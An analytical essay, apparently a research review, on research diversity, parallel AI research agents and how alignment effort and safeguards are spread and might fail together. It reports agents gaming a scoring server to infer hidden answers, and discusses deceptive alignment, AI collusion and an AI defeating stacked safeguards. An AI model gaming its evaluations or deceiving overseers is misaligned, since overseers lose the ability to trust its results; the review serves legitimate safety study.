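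These findings support Hopenhayn and Squintani's prediction that researchers crowd into the best problems and solve them too soon. They are weaker evidence that too many people work on those problems, since a planner would also assign more teams to more valuable problems. But that argument holds only if one team might succeed where another fails. Two teams that use standard methods on the same protein are likely to get the same answer, so the second adds little beyond a check on the first.

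The study does not directly test whether rivals choose methods that are too alike, which is the question in Dasgupta and Maskin's model. The structural-genomics groups give some idea of how a planner would choose proteins, because their funder asked them to cover neglected ones. Scientists who depend on publications would find it hard to do that work, because so few of those structures appear in journals.

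### What scientists choose to study

A few studies have measured variety across whole fields. In *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015) used millions of papers and patents from 30 years of biomedical chemistry to build a network of chemicals, linking two chemicals when a relationship between them had been published. They called a chemical important if it already had many links, and a question difficult if it connected chemicals far apart in the network.

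Rzhetsky and colleagues used the pattern of new links to infer what kind of question scientists tended to choose. Scientists mostly added knowledge around chemicals that were already important, and became more conservative over time. Rzhetsky and colleagues then simulated thousands of other strategies on part of the map. The usual strategy worked well when a field was new, but others uncovered the map's relationships much faster once the field had matured. Scientists would have made discoveries faster if they had taken more risks and published their failures.

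This is one of the few studies that compares scientists' actual choices with better ones, and it supports the prediction that career incentives make research too similar. But the simulation scores strategies by how quickly they find links, so the result depends on how well a link stands for a useful discovery. A new fact about a much-studied protein may be worth more to patients than ten facts about an obscure one. The map also comes from published relationships, and nobody knows how many of the neglected questions have interesting answers.

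*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41.3 million research papers and found a similar difference between what helps a scientist and what helps a field. Scientists who used AI tools published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who didn't. But the range of topics shrank by about 5% when researchers adopted AI. A likely reason is that AI tools work best on topics that already have plenty of data, which encourages researchers to choose those topics.

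Scientists choose whether to use AI, so some of the difference in output between users and non-users may reflect differences between the scientists themselves. The narrowing of topics is harder to interpret, because the lost 5% might have contained good ideas or topics that deserved less attention, and we can't tell which from a count of topics. Bryan and colleagues estimated the best allocation of Covid-19 research, but few studies do this.

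A funder could measure the value of neglected work more directly by funding a random selection of proposals outside the favoured approaches and comparing their results with those of the proposals it would normally have funded next. The experiment would have to be large, because few projects succeed. It would need about 430 proposals in each group to have a good chance of telling a 10% success rate from a 5% rate, and about 2,300 in each to tell 2% from 1%.

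## Do AI research agents working in parallel repeat each other?

Experiments on variety in research are slow and expensive with human scientists, but much cheaper with AI research agents. A research agent is a language model that can propose ideas, write and run code, and use the results to decide what to try next. A funder can set several copies of one model to work on the same problem for a few thousand dollars each. But the copies have the same training, so they may all start with the same idea. In 2026, researchers working with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested whether this happens and how much it matters.

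### Nine copies of Claude

In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*) gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem in AI alignment. If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to train them using judgments that are less reliable than the systems' own. In the experiment, a small language model stood in for the people. It judged which of two chatbot replies was better, making many mistakes, and the agents looked for ways to train a larger model on those judgments so that it outperformed the small one.

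The score was the share of the performance gap recovered. It is 0 if the larger model does no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher picks the better reply 60% of the time and the larger model would pick it 80% of the time after training on correct labels. A score of 0.23 then means the larger model picks the better reply 64.6% of the time, and a score of 0.97 means 79.4%.

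Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best score was 0.23. The nine agents then reached 0.97 in five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour. Each agent had its own workspace but could read the findings and code that the others posted on a shared forum.

This comparison favours the agents. The researchers were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers to the scoring server as often as they liked, so they were in effect choosing methods by their results on the test questions. Their result of 0.97 is therefore probably too high, though that matters less when comparing teams of agents with each other.

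### Different starting points

Wen and colleagues ran two teams of nine agents. In one team, a person gave each agent a different direction. One agent started with tools for examining a model's internal workings, for example, and another with changing how much weight each training example gets. Wen and colleagues called these directions "very ambiguous and short" (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 454*). The agents in the other team had no separate directions.

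| Who worked on the problem | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Two researchers tuning earlier methods | 0.23 |
| Nine agents without separate directions | A little under 0.69 |
| Nine agents with different vague directions | 0.97 |

The middle figure is approximate, because Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives it only as "almost triple the human baseline". The agents without directions still did much better than the human researchers, but they left almost a third of the gap unclosed, compared with 3% for the agents with directions.

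To measure how alike the ideas were, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families of method, such as filtering the training data or self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. At each point in the experiment they calculated the Shannon entropy of the team's choices,

H = −Σ pᵢ·log₂(pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of agents working in family i. If all nine agents work in one family, H is 0 bits. If they work in nine different families, it is 3.17 bits. If five agents choose self-training and two other families have two agents each, H is 1.44 bits, which is about as varied as 2.7 equally popular families.

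Without separate directions, the agents quickly concentrated on a few families of methods, including self-training, and the entropy collapsed. The agents with different directions stayed spread out and succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. Five of the methods that Wen and colleagues describe work in quite different ways and scored between 0.62 and 0.93. Researchers who had funded only their favourite directions would probably have missed some of these.

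More detailed instructions made the results worse. When the agents had to follow a fixed sequence of steps, they rushed into full training runs before checking whether an idea's premise was true. Agents that chose their own steps first tested the premise using little compute. Wen and colleagues also tried having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and progress was much slower. Too many of the ideas were of the same kind, such as self-training, and extra rounds of sampling and debate reduced this repetition but did not eliminate it. Many of the ideas sounded good but failed in practice. These findings come from development runs, which Wen and colleagues did not repeat at full scale.

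The main comparison has only one team of each kind. The nine agents in a team read one another's findings, so they don't count as nine independent trials, and another pair of teams might have produced a larger or smaller difference. The researchers computed confidence intervals for entropy by resampling the agents within each team, so the intervals don't measure how much results would vary from team to team.

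The agents' methods also did less well elsewhere. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics but 0.47 on computer code. Another scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code. When Wen and colleagues tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model, with Anthropic's own training system, performance rose by 0.5 points, which could be chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the paper identifies it as one that had scored 0.78. The researchers suspect that they measured Sonnet 4's preferences too crudely, and they tried only one way of measuring them.

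### Starting from human ideas

A larger study in August gave human researchers a bigger part in choosing the directions. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known faults in language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each fault, five agents proposed training methods and tested each one on a small model with about 30 minutes of training. The agents shared a forum and a leaderboard.

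Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, who could spend up to eight hours on each idea. They ran 30 teams that each started from one of these ideas and 30 that chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well.

We can learn little about variety from that result, because all five agents in a team started from the same idea. In a second experiment, on jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues ran seven teams in which each agent got a different human idea, seven in which all the agents shared one human idea, and seven with no human ideas.

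The teams with five ideas started out more varied, at 1.9 bits compared with 1.5 for the teams that shared one. The maximum was 3 bits, because there were eight families of method. The difference disappeared after about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were at about 0.4 bits, roughly the value when ten of the last eleven methods belong to one family. The teams with no human ideas finished slightly ahead on average, but the final scores were too close to separate the three kinds of team.

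The agents also converged on similar methods for other faults. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this convergence to the published literature, where one method often dominates. On two faults, however, the agents switched to a different type of training about halfway through because it worked better.

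The human ideas may also have been less different from the agents' ideas than they looked. For deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method were both based on training a model to give the same honest answer with or without pressure. People who have read the same papers as the agents may not add much variety.

### Do the two studies conflict?

Both studies found that copies of Claude converge when nothing keeps them apart. In the April study, different starting points kept the agents spread out and improved their score, but in the August study the agents converged again and their score didn't improve.

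The instructions may explain part of this. In August, the agents had to implement a specific human idea first, and could drop it if something else clearly worked better. An agent can test and reject a specific idea within a few attempts, but it can make many more attempts at a vague direction before it has a reason to give up.

The April and August problems also differed. Before the August agents proposed anything, other agents wrote them a survey of the published methods. If a standard method is already close to the best available, agents lose little by all starting from it. On the April problem, tuning the earlier methods had closed less than a quarter of the gap, so agents had more to gain from trying something else.

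The April result may be partly luck, since it rests on two teams. The August experiment with five ideas had seven teams of each kind, but it covered only one fault. The two entropy figures aren't comparable, because one is for nine agents at a given moment and the other is for a team's last eleven methods. A better test would give several teams vague directions and several others specific ideas, all on the same problem.

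Chen and colleagues also tried to force variety throughout a run. In tests on sycophancy and power seeking, an agent could train a method only if a separate model judged the idea surprising enough. For sycophancy, the best method closed 34% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 23% without the rule. For power seeking, the best method closed 41% with or without the rule. In open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the best method found under the rule did much better than the one found without it on power seeking, but worse on sycophancy. They warn that repeated runs of the same set-up can differ a lot, so these results are only suggestive.

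Keeping the agents apart might preserve variety, but they may make less progress. In another test on sycophancy, five agents that couldn't see one another's results closed 17% of the gap, compared with 23% for agents that could. Each figure again comes from a single run. Programmers in the contest described earlier faced a similar trade-off between improving on others' work and trying something new.

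### Copies that work alone

The agents in both studies could share their findings, so we can't tell whether they converged because they had the same training or because they followed whichever agent was ahead. Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) studied separate runs of one agent in *Fork-and-Flush*. Runs on the same task often got stuck at very different scores, and giving them much more computing time didn't close the gap. Each run stayed in one region of possible solutions, which Cai and colleagues call an "idea basin". Copies of a model can therefore end up in different regions, depending partly on where they happen to start.

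Their remedy was to split a run into several parallel ones at regular intervals. Each new run kept the files but started with an empty conversation, and after a fixed time the agent continued from whichever run had the best score. Across 13 tasks, this scored 66.0% higher than one long run, and 44.4% higher than the best of several independent runs with the same total computing time. These figures imply that the best independent run scored about 15% higher than the single long run. So running copies helps even when they have the same instructions, but in these tasks it helped much more when the agents regularly restarted from the best work so far.

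Using different models might also help, but how much depends on why agents converge. *Beneath the Diff* (2026), a study of automated research on computer code, suggests that agents narrow their range of changes to those that reliably raise the score, whether or not those changes improve the system. A model from another company would have the same incentive. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more errors, even across companies, which is another reason not to count different models as independent. People who use AI tools may not add variety either, since Hao and colleagues found that scientists who adopted them covered slightly fewer topics.

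Agents may also repeat earlier work. *Beneath the Diff* cites research by Gupta and Pruthi (2025) showing that AI-generated research ideas often reuse existing work without credit. A funder could then pay several agents to rediscover a published method.

### What another copy is worth

The number of agents that can run in parallel is becoming less of a constraint. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on one mathematical problem in September 2026, and warns that such groups may be prone to groupthink.

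Suppose a success is worth $1 million and each agent has a 10% chance of finding one. The table shows how many agents a funder should start if the agents' results are independent, and how many if they all depend on one assumption that has a 50% chance of being true. The cost per agent in the middle row is close to that in the April experiment.

| Cost of one agent | Independent agents | Chance of success | Agents that share an assumption | Chance of success |
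|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 16 | 81% | 8 | 42% |
| $2,000 | 38 | 98% | 18 | 49% |
| $200 | 59 | 99.8% | 28 | 49.9% |

If the agents share an assumption, cutting the cost of each agent from $2,000 to $200 raises the chance of success by less than one percentage point. Adding 18 agents at $2,000 each that depend on a separate assumption, just as likely to be true, would raise the chance from 49% to 74%. The increase would be worth about $250,000, and the added agents would cost $36,000.

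A funder could therefore afford to pay people to look for a different assumption. Chen and colleagues paid their researchers $150 an hour, so an idea that took the full eight hours cost $1,200. With these numbers, buying the idea and running 18 agents on it would be worthwhile if it had more than about a 12% chance of not sharing the first group's weakness. The jailbreak experiment suggests that this chance may be small when everyone draws on the same literature, and that agents may soon abandon the new idea.

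Agents taking different approaches can still share one weakness, the test that scores them. In the April experiment, some agents worked out the correct answers to the five questions they were least sure about by submitting each possible answer and seeing which one raised the score. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and ignored the teacher. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and they disqualified the ones they detected.

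Chen and colleagues tested whether methods developed against a single benchmark also work on others. They ran three teams of eight agents on jailbreaks, scored each team on a different benchmark, and accepted 405 methods in all. Every team improved on its own benchmark. But when the researchers tried each team's best method on three benchmarks that team had never seen, the average change was within 0.03 of zero, on a scale where 1 is a perfect score. In the main study, where agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once, the top method for each of the ten faults also did better than the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. A funder who can already run dozens of copies may gain more from paying for another benchmark than from adding agents.

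## How is alignment effort spread, and would the agendas fail together?

Nobody planned the present portfolio of alignment research. AI companies, charities, governments and individual researchers each decided what to work on, so the only way to learn how the effort is spread is to count it. The fullest count is *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a project of Arb Research and the third in an annual series. It has about 800 links to papers, posts and organisations, up from about 200 in the 2023 edition. The increase exaggerates the field's growth because, as the reviewers explain in *Methodology*, they also searched harder.

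The 2025 edition covers the year to the end of November 2025. The reviewers collected more than 2,000 links, kept about 700, and sorted them into agendas, with a language model doing the first pass. They spent about two hours on each agenda and asked 50 safety researchers to check the parts they knew best. The table counts the papers and posts under each agenda, excluding the separate lists for each company.

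| Kind of work | Agendas | Papers and posts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping or constraining a model's behaviour without looking inside it | 25 | 222 | 29% |
| Interpretability (studying a model's internal workings) | 14 | 202 | 26% |
| Evaluations (testing what models can and will do) | 12 | 183 | 24% |
| Theory | 9 | 65 | 8% |
| Aligning many AI systems, or AI with groups of people | 6 | 62 | 8% |
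| Using AI to supervise AI | 5 | 25 | 3% |
| Systems that are safe by construction | 3 | 13 | 2% |

Four agendas account for 22% of the total: attacking models to see what goes wrong (57), breaking a model's internal activity into features people can interpret (44), testing capabilities (34), and working out which parts of a model do what (33). Several others have only two entries.

The reviewers used only public information and admit that they mostly capture work that is easy to write a paper about, so unusual or early-stage agendas are probably larger than they look. Some details are also wrong. One researcher reported that the three titles in an entry on their work were invented, although the links were correct.

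### People, companies and money

Paper counts are a poor measure of effort inside companies, which publish only some of their work. The review lists 18 papers on "iterative alignment", which means using training to adjust a model's behaviour, during or after its main training run. The reviewers estimate that more than 500 people work on it "in some sense", in the teams that finish models at most AI companies. They put 100 to 200 people on reverse-engineering models and 1 to 10 on Scientist AI, a proposal for powerful systems that explain the world but don't pursue goals. These estimates can't be added up, because one person can appear under several agendas.

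*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates a very different total, of about 600 people working full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on policy, advocacy and similar work. Its author looked up the staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications of some 70 technical organisations and made an intuitive guess for each. Readers thought the count missed dozens of organisations, and one inferred from earlier upward revisions that the true number was probably 50% to 100% higher.

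The estimates of more than 500 people on a single agenda and 600 in the whole field are hard to reconcile unless they use different definitions of safety work. The 600 are on teams that work full-time on safety, while the 500 include company staff who make models both more useful and better behaved. If we add the two groups together, the 500 make up about 45% of the total, or 30% to 36% if the 600 should really be 900 to 1,200. The companies' dedicated safety teams add to that share, so around half of the effort may be inside AI companies, but the share depends mostly on what counts as alignment.

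Funding is harder to trace, because the reviewers name some funders but didn't collate public funding figures. Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, paid for the review and is listed as a funder of at least 23 of the 74 agendas it covers. A mistaken belief at Coefficient Giving could therefore affect nearly a third of the agendas. Companies pay for most of the iterative work.

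Calls for proposals and lists of priorities record what somebody would like researchers to do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for example, has chapters on assessing risks and on developing trustworthy systems, but it is about which topics deserve attention, not how many people work on them.

The reviewers also guessed how hard each agenda assumes alignment will be. Of the 62 agendas with a guess, 25 aim at an average case, 19 at a pessimistic one and 18 at the worst case. The number of agendas is a poor guide to how people are spread across these cases, because the 500 or more people in the post-training teams all work on the average case.

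### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Many agendas protect the field only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, tried to work out which ones would. They released the paper in October 2025 and published it in conference proceedings the following July. It covers seven techniques:

- **RLHF** (reinforcement learning from human feedback): people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer.
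- **RLAIF**: another AI system does the rating, following written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong generalisation**: a weaker system's judgments train a stronger one, as in the April experiment with nine copies of Claude.
- **Debate**: two AI systems argue opposite sides, and a person picks the winner.
- **Representation engineering**: researchers find the internal patterns that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken them.
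- **Scientist AI**: the system described above, which answers questions but has no goals to pursue.
- **Iterated amplification**: a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, a new system learns from the combined result, and the cycle repeats.

Dung and Mai define a failure mode of a technique as a condition that gives the technique a non-negligible chance of failing. They chose seven general conditions that might affect many techniques at once.

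| Condition | Techniques it could defeat | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the technique's cost in money or performance | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | – |
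| AI systems collude with one another | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on one narrow bad task makes a model misbehave broadly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | – |
| Checking work isn't much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | – |
| Models behave well in training but badly in new situations | All except Scientist AI | – |

They judged the 49 pairings by argument. For example, RLHF fails with extremely capable systems because people can't tell whether a statement far beyond their own knowledge is true. It can't fail through collusion because the feedback comes directly from many people. Experimenters have produced broad misbehaviour through narrow training in models already trained with RLHF, so RLHF doesn't prevent it.

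RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation share five of the seven failure conditions. They fail together for the same reason they are attractive to companies, which is that they are cheap and fit the way companies already build models. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of those conditions but are expensive. Debate and representation engineering have almost opposite weaknesses, and only bad behaviour in new situations clearly makes both fail.

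Alignment effort is concentrated on the cheap techniques. Iterative alignment, which includes RLHF and RLAIF, has 500 or more people working on it. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025) estimates that 2 to 20 people work on that agenda. The review lists six papers on debate and two on Scientist AI, and has no separate agenda for iterated amplification.

### How far to trust the judgments

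As a rough illustration, suppose that each condition has an independent 10% chance of arising and always defeats the techniques listed beside it. If we count the unclear cases as safe, RLHF fails 41% of the time. The table shows what a second technique would add if the two could be combined and either was enough on its own.

| Second technique | Chance that it fails alone | Chance that it and RLHF both fail |
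|---|---|---|
| RLAIF | 47% | 41% |
| Weak-to-strong | 47% | 41% |
| Debate | 41% | 35% |
| Representation engineering | 19% | 19% |
| Iterated amplification | 19% | 13% |
| Scientist AI | 10% | 4% |

RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation add no protection beyond RLHF, because everything that makes RLHF fail makes them fail too. If RLAIF's failures were independent of RLHF's, both would fail only 19% of the time.

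The weakest assumption here is that every failure mode is equally likely, and anyone who compares agendas by counting their failure modes makes the same assumption. If early deception had a 60% chance and the others stayed at 10%, RLHF and representation engineering would both fail 64% of the time, compared with 38% for RLHF and debate. Representation engineering would then be a worse partner for RLHF than debate, even though it has fewer failure modes. Dung and Mai don't estimate any of these chances.

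A condition may also defeat a technique only some of the time, and a "non-negligible" chance of failure could cover a wide range of probabilities. If each condition gave each technique it affects an independent 50% chance of failing, RLHF would fail 23% of the time, and RLHF and RLAIF would both fail 13% of the time. A second layer would then be well worth having even if it had the same weaknesses as the first.

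Some of the overlap arises because Dung and Mai treat extreme capability and sudden jumps as one condition. By their own explanations, RLHF has trouble with extreme capability, however gradually it arrives, while RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have trouble with jumps. If the condition is split in two, with a 10% chance for each half, the chance that RLHF and weak-to-strong generalisation both fail falls from 41% to 36%.

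The paper's table and text disagree in a few places. In the table, early deception and collusion are not failure modes of iterated amplification, but the text says the systems working on the subtasks may be prone to both. If the text is right, the chance that iterated amplification and RLHF both fail rises from 13% to 23%, and representation engineering becomes the better technique to pair with RLHF. The text also treats extreme capability as a failure mode of Scientist AI, while the table marks it unclear. If we count both of Scientist AI's unclear cases as failures, its figure rises from 4% to 16%, still lower than the figures for the three cheap techniques.

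A more serious problem is that the techniques that come out best have not been built at full scale. Researchers know that RLHF doesn't prevent broad misbehaviour because they have tried it. Dung and Mai judge that Scientist AI avoids broad misbehaviour because there is "no particular reason" to expect it in a system trained so differently. They judge that debate avoids early deception because of a mathematical proof that honest strategies succeed under idealised conditions, but they say that whether debate works in practice is an open question. Untried techniques have had fewer chances to fail, so some of their advantage may disappear when somebody builds them.

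Dung and Mai point out that the list of conditions isn't complete either. Two AI systems can miss the same problem without colluding if they make the same mistakes, and Kim and colleagues found that language models often do. Shared mistakes would weaken RLAIF, weak-to-strong generalisation and any debate with an AI judge.

Dung and Mai also left out monitoring, evaluations and other safeguards for imperfectly aligned systems, although these make up a large part of the field's published work. They think these safeguards are promising layers of defense because they work so differently. Including them would probably make the field look more varied, at least to someone who expects monitors to keep up with the systems they watch.

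Given these qualifications, the most believable result is that RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are close to one another. They use similar training signals and start from the same kind of model, and the result holds under most changes to individual marks. The ranking of the others depends much more on guesses.

### Other ways to look for shared weaknesses

*Orthodox Problems*, part of the 2025 Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, is a rough attempt to find out what the agendas have in common. It takes thirteen core problems from a 2023 list and counts the agendas that would help with each if they succeeded. Twenty-nine would help with goals that generalise badly to new situations, 26 with systems that fool human supervisors, and 24 with the difficulty of specifying human values. Six of the problems have four agendas or fewer, and no agenda would help if a plan for preventing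 catastrophe were too complex for people to check.

Bad generalisation is thus both the best-covered problem on this list and the most widely shared weakness in Dung and Mai's table. These results are compatible because many people can work on a problem that also threatens most of what they do. If the 29 agendas share an assumption, they provide much less protection than their number suggests. The reviewers' matches are best guesses, and the list represents one particular view of the field.

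The review's entries on individual agendas come closer to naming assumptions. Inference-time steering changes a model's internal activity or its output probabilities while it runs. In inoculation prompting, developers ask a model for mild misbehaviour during training so that the misbehaviour is less likely to spread. Although the two methods look quite different, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Inference-time* (2025) and *Inoculation prompting* (2025) list the same assumptions behind them, word for word. These include that trained models don't develop hidden goals of their own, that models find it hard to deceive people without practice, and that alignment is a fairly superficial feature of a model.

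The list has seven assumptions of this kind. If each independently had a 90% chance of being true, there would be only a 48% chance that all seven were true, and both agendas might fail otherwise. But the reviewers wrote the list, and they may have copied it from one entry to the other to save time. The researchers might say that their method would still be useful if some of the assumptions were false.

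### Layers of protection and rival bets

People who argue for variety in alignment research often mean one of two things. They may want several techniques protecting the same AI system at once, so that it stays safe if any one of them works, which engineers call defence in depth. Or they may want researchers to pursue several agendas because nobody knows which will work, with developers eventually using the best. Dung and Mai are mainly concerned with defence in depth, while the economic models discussed earlier are mostly about pursuing competing approaches.

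In both cases the bad outcome is that everything fails, so correlation hurts both, but by different amounts. Dung and Mai's example has ten layers, each with a 10% chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is one in ten billion, and if they always fail together, it is 10%. If there is even a 1% chance of something that defeats all ten, the chance of disaster is about 1%, a hundred million times the independent figure, and adding more layers won't reduce it.

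A small shared risk matters less for rival bets with long odds than for stacked layers. In the earlier example of ten approaches with a 10% chance each, a 50% chance that all ten rested on a false assumption lowered the chance of at least one success by 20 points. A 1% chance would lower it by only about a quarter of a point. So someone stacking layers has to worry about unlikely shared weaknesses, whereas a funder choosing bets can concentrate on assumptions that are seriously in doubt.

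Techniques used as layers also have to work together. According to Dung and Mai, RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong generalisation and representation engineering combine easily, because developers can apply all of them to a model that has already learned most of its abilities. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a system learns its abilities and its alignment in the same process, and Scientist AI needs new architectures and training methods. The techniques that would add most in the table above are therefore among the hardest to combine with others. For now, it makes more sense to treat them as rival bets and to use RLHF and RLAIF as layers.

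Layered safeguards can stop a disaster even if nobody knows which one worked, but when agendas are rival bets, a successful one is useful only if developers can recognise it and are willing to switch to it. Dung and Mai doubt that private companies would pay for Scientist AI if it made their products less capable, and think publicly funded projects would be better placed to pursue it.

A technique can also fall between a layer and a bet. Dung and Mai suggest keeping some methods in reserve in case conditions change. For example, if models began to resist being shut down, developers could switch to a training method designed to prevent that. The Manhattan Project's small implosion group was a backup of this kind.

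### When the system itself looks for the holes

Defence in depth, the practice of stacking safeguards, comes from fields where failures are accidental. *Plans to build AGI with nuclear reactor-like safety lack*, a magazine article about Dung and Mai's preprint, reports that Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published documents promising defence in depth. Dung told the magazine that there had been little systematic thinking about what the promise means. A reader objected that studying correlations between safeguard failures is beside the point if the AI system is an intelligent adversary, because it could make safeguards that would normally fail separately fail together. The article's author accepted the criticism.

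The objection is strong for layers of safeguards. If a misaligned system could wait for a moment when several safeguards were weak, any estimate based on ordinary failures would be too optimistic. *The solution to alignment is many not one*, a 2023 post that argues for layers, concedes this but replies that the system won't know exactly which techniques its developers have used, so it can't plan to defeat them all. That helps only while developers keep their safeguards secret, and they publish many of them in papers that later models may be trained on.

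The analysis is still useful against an adversary, but some conditions then matter more than others, above all early deception. This is another reason not to count them equally. In Dung and Mai's table, only debate, Scientist AI and iterated amplification are unaffected by early deception, and in the text they express doubt about iterated amplification. The objection is weaker for rival bets, because whether a research agenda rests on a false assumption doesn't depend on an AI system's goals. However, a deceptive system could still make a failed agenda look like a success.

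## How should alignment effort be divided among rival agendas?

People who work on alignment disagree about whether being different from the others is a reason to fund a research agenda. Some want the field to pursue agendas that rest on many different assumptions, since nobody knows which are true. Others want each researcher to work on whatever looks most promising, and think it a good sign when several people independently arrive at the same problem. The economic models can help settle this, but some of their assumptions fit alignment badly.

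### Covering different assumptions

Safety researchers have to prepare for AI systems whose design nobody knows yet. For that reason, Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, argued that different teams should work under different assumptions, so that at least some of them are likely to be right. She compared research groups by their views on four questions:

- Will future systems resemble present ones? Researchers who think so test current systems, and those who don't tend to prefer theory.
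- How abstractly should researchers attack a problem?
- Should they define a concept such as "harm" directly, or train a system on human feedback about it?
- Will a powerful AI be one unified agent, or many separately trained parts that can check one another?

She then looked for reasonable answers that few people were working on, such as a system made of many parts. She thought the research of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on mathematical theory, was controversial but useful to the field because nobody else was exploring its combination of assumptions.

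Krakovna's reasoning is close to the rule for adding an outsider to a family of approaches, but she doesn't account for how likely each assumption is to be true. An assumption can be reasonable and neglected but so unlikely that work based on it adds almost nothing. It is also hard to list the right assumptions in advance. Her list included learning from human feedback, which companies now use widely, but her examples of current systems were game-playing and other agents that learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning). She didn't mention language models, the subject of most alignment work today.

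In 2022 Adam Shimi, a researcher at the London company Conjecture, made a different case for variety. He wanted more conceptual researchers, who work on what the alignment problem is and what would count as a solution. He thought no existing approach was a complete answer and that hard scientific problems are usually solved with evidence from many angles. He blamed the lack of variety largely on mentoring. Newcomers who learned from a few established researchers also adopted their view of the problem, and those who started alone got almost no feedback.

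None of the economic models includes this cause of similarity. In the models, researchers know all the options and crowd together because of how rewards or profits work. If Shimi was right, better prizes would not help much, because people can't choose an approach that has never occurred to them.

The latest argument for variety is based on the growth in funding. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. A funder with little money worries most about paying for the wrong project, but as its budget grows, it may do more harm by missing good projects that its usual tests don't identify. Some advocates of variety therefore want many independent bets, including projects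 whose value nobody can judge in advance.

Spreading money across rival routes to a single result can raise the expected value, meaning the average payoff. In that case, spreading the money doesn't conflict with choosing projects by expected value, though it is sometimes presented as an alternative.

It is also easy to add variety that doesn't protect against a shared weakness. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a language model. A model trained on the public's principles was as capable as one trained on principles written by Anthropic's experts, and less biased. That is a good reason to ask the public, but both models learned through RLAIF and would share its weaknesses no matter who wrote the principles.

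### What happened to Refine

Shimi tested his idea with Refine, a three-month programme at Conjecture that began in August 2022. Its five participants worked with a mentor who had no agenda of his own to teach, and spent most of their time generating ideas, getting feedback and writing. The aim was to produce researchers with "their own radically different agendas".

By that measure, none of the five succeeded. According to Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from existing ones. A third was still developing an idea, a fourth had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth wanted more training before working on alignment. Still, the participants published about 25 posts, and all the participants said they would highly recommend the programme.

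Shimi had wanted to recruit unusual people but thought he had advertised in the usual places. He had used websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, two overlapping communities with a long interest in AI risk, so he was never going to recruit a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought he should have selected more strongly for people who could generate their own ideas and tolerate working alone, and should have taught the existing research earlier.

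He ended Refine after one round because doing it properly would have taken more effort, a larger mentoring programme called SERI MATS was already training conceptual researchers well, and he thought his own research was more neglected. He had also come to doubt the goal, because training people to find new directions leaves the hardest question, what researchers need to do to solve alignment, to somebody else. He thought that could be sensible if there was plenty of time or if the trainer had no ideas, but he had a plan of his own.

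Refine is weak evidence against trying to create variety. If each of its five participants had an independent 10% chance of producing a radically different agenda, there would still be a 59% chance that none of them did, and three months is a short time to develop one. Refine is better evidence about recruitment, because its open invitation to think differently mostly reached people who already read the same websites.

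### When researchers arrive at the same problem

The opposing view is that nobody should choose an approach to be different. Going deeper into an existing agenda may offer the best chance of success, and researchers probably work better on ideas they believe in. If several people each judge the same direction the most promising, their agreement is evidence for it.

In AXRP's *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, the independent alignment researcher John Wentworth said that he, Scott Garrabrant and Paul Christiano were all working on basically the same problem, namely what abstraction is and where human concepts come from. They had started from "extremely different directions", in his case biology and economics. He called this convergent evolution, by analogy with unrelated species that develop similar features. In his view, newcomers start by asking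 how to align an AI and take years to find the main obstacles, while he had already met the same obstacles in other fields.

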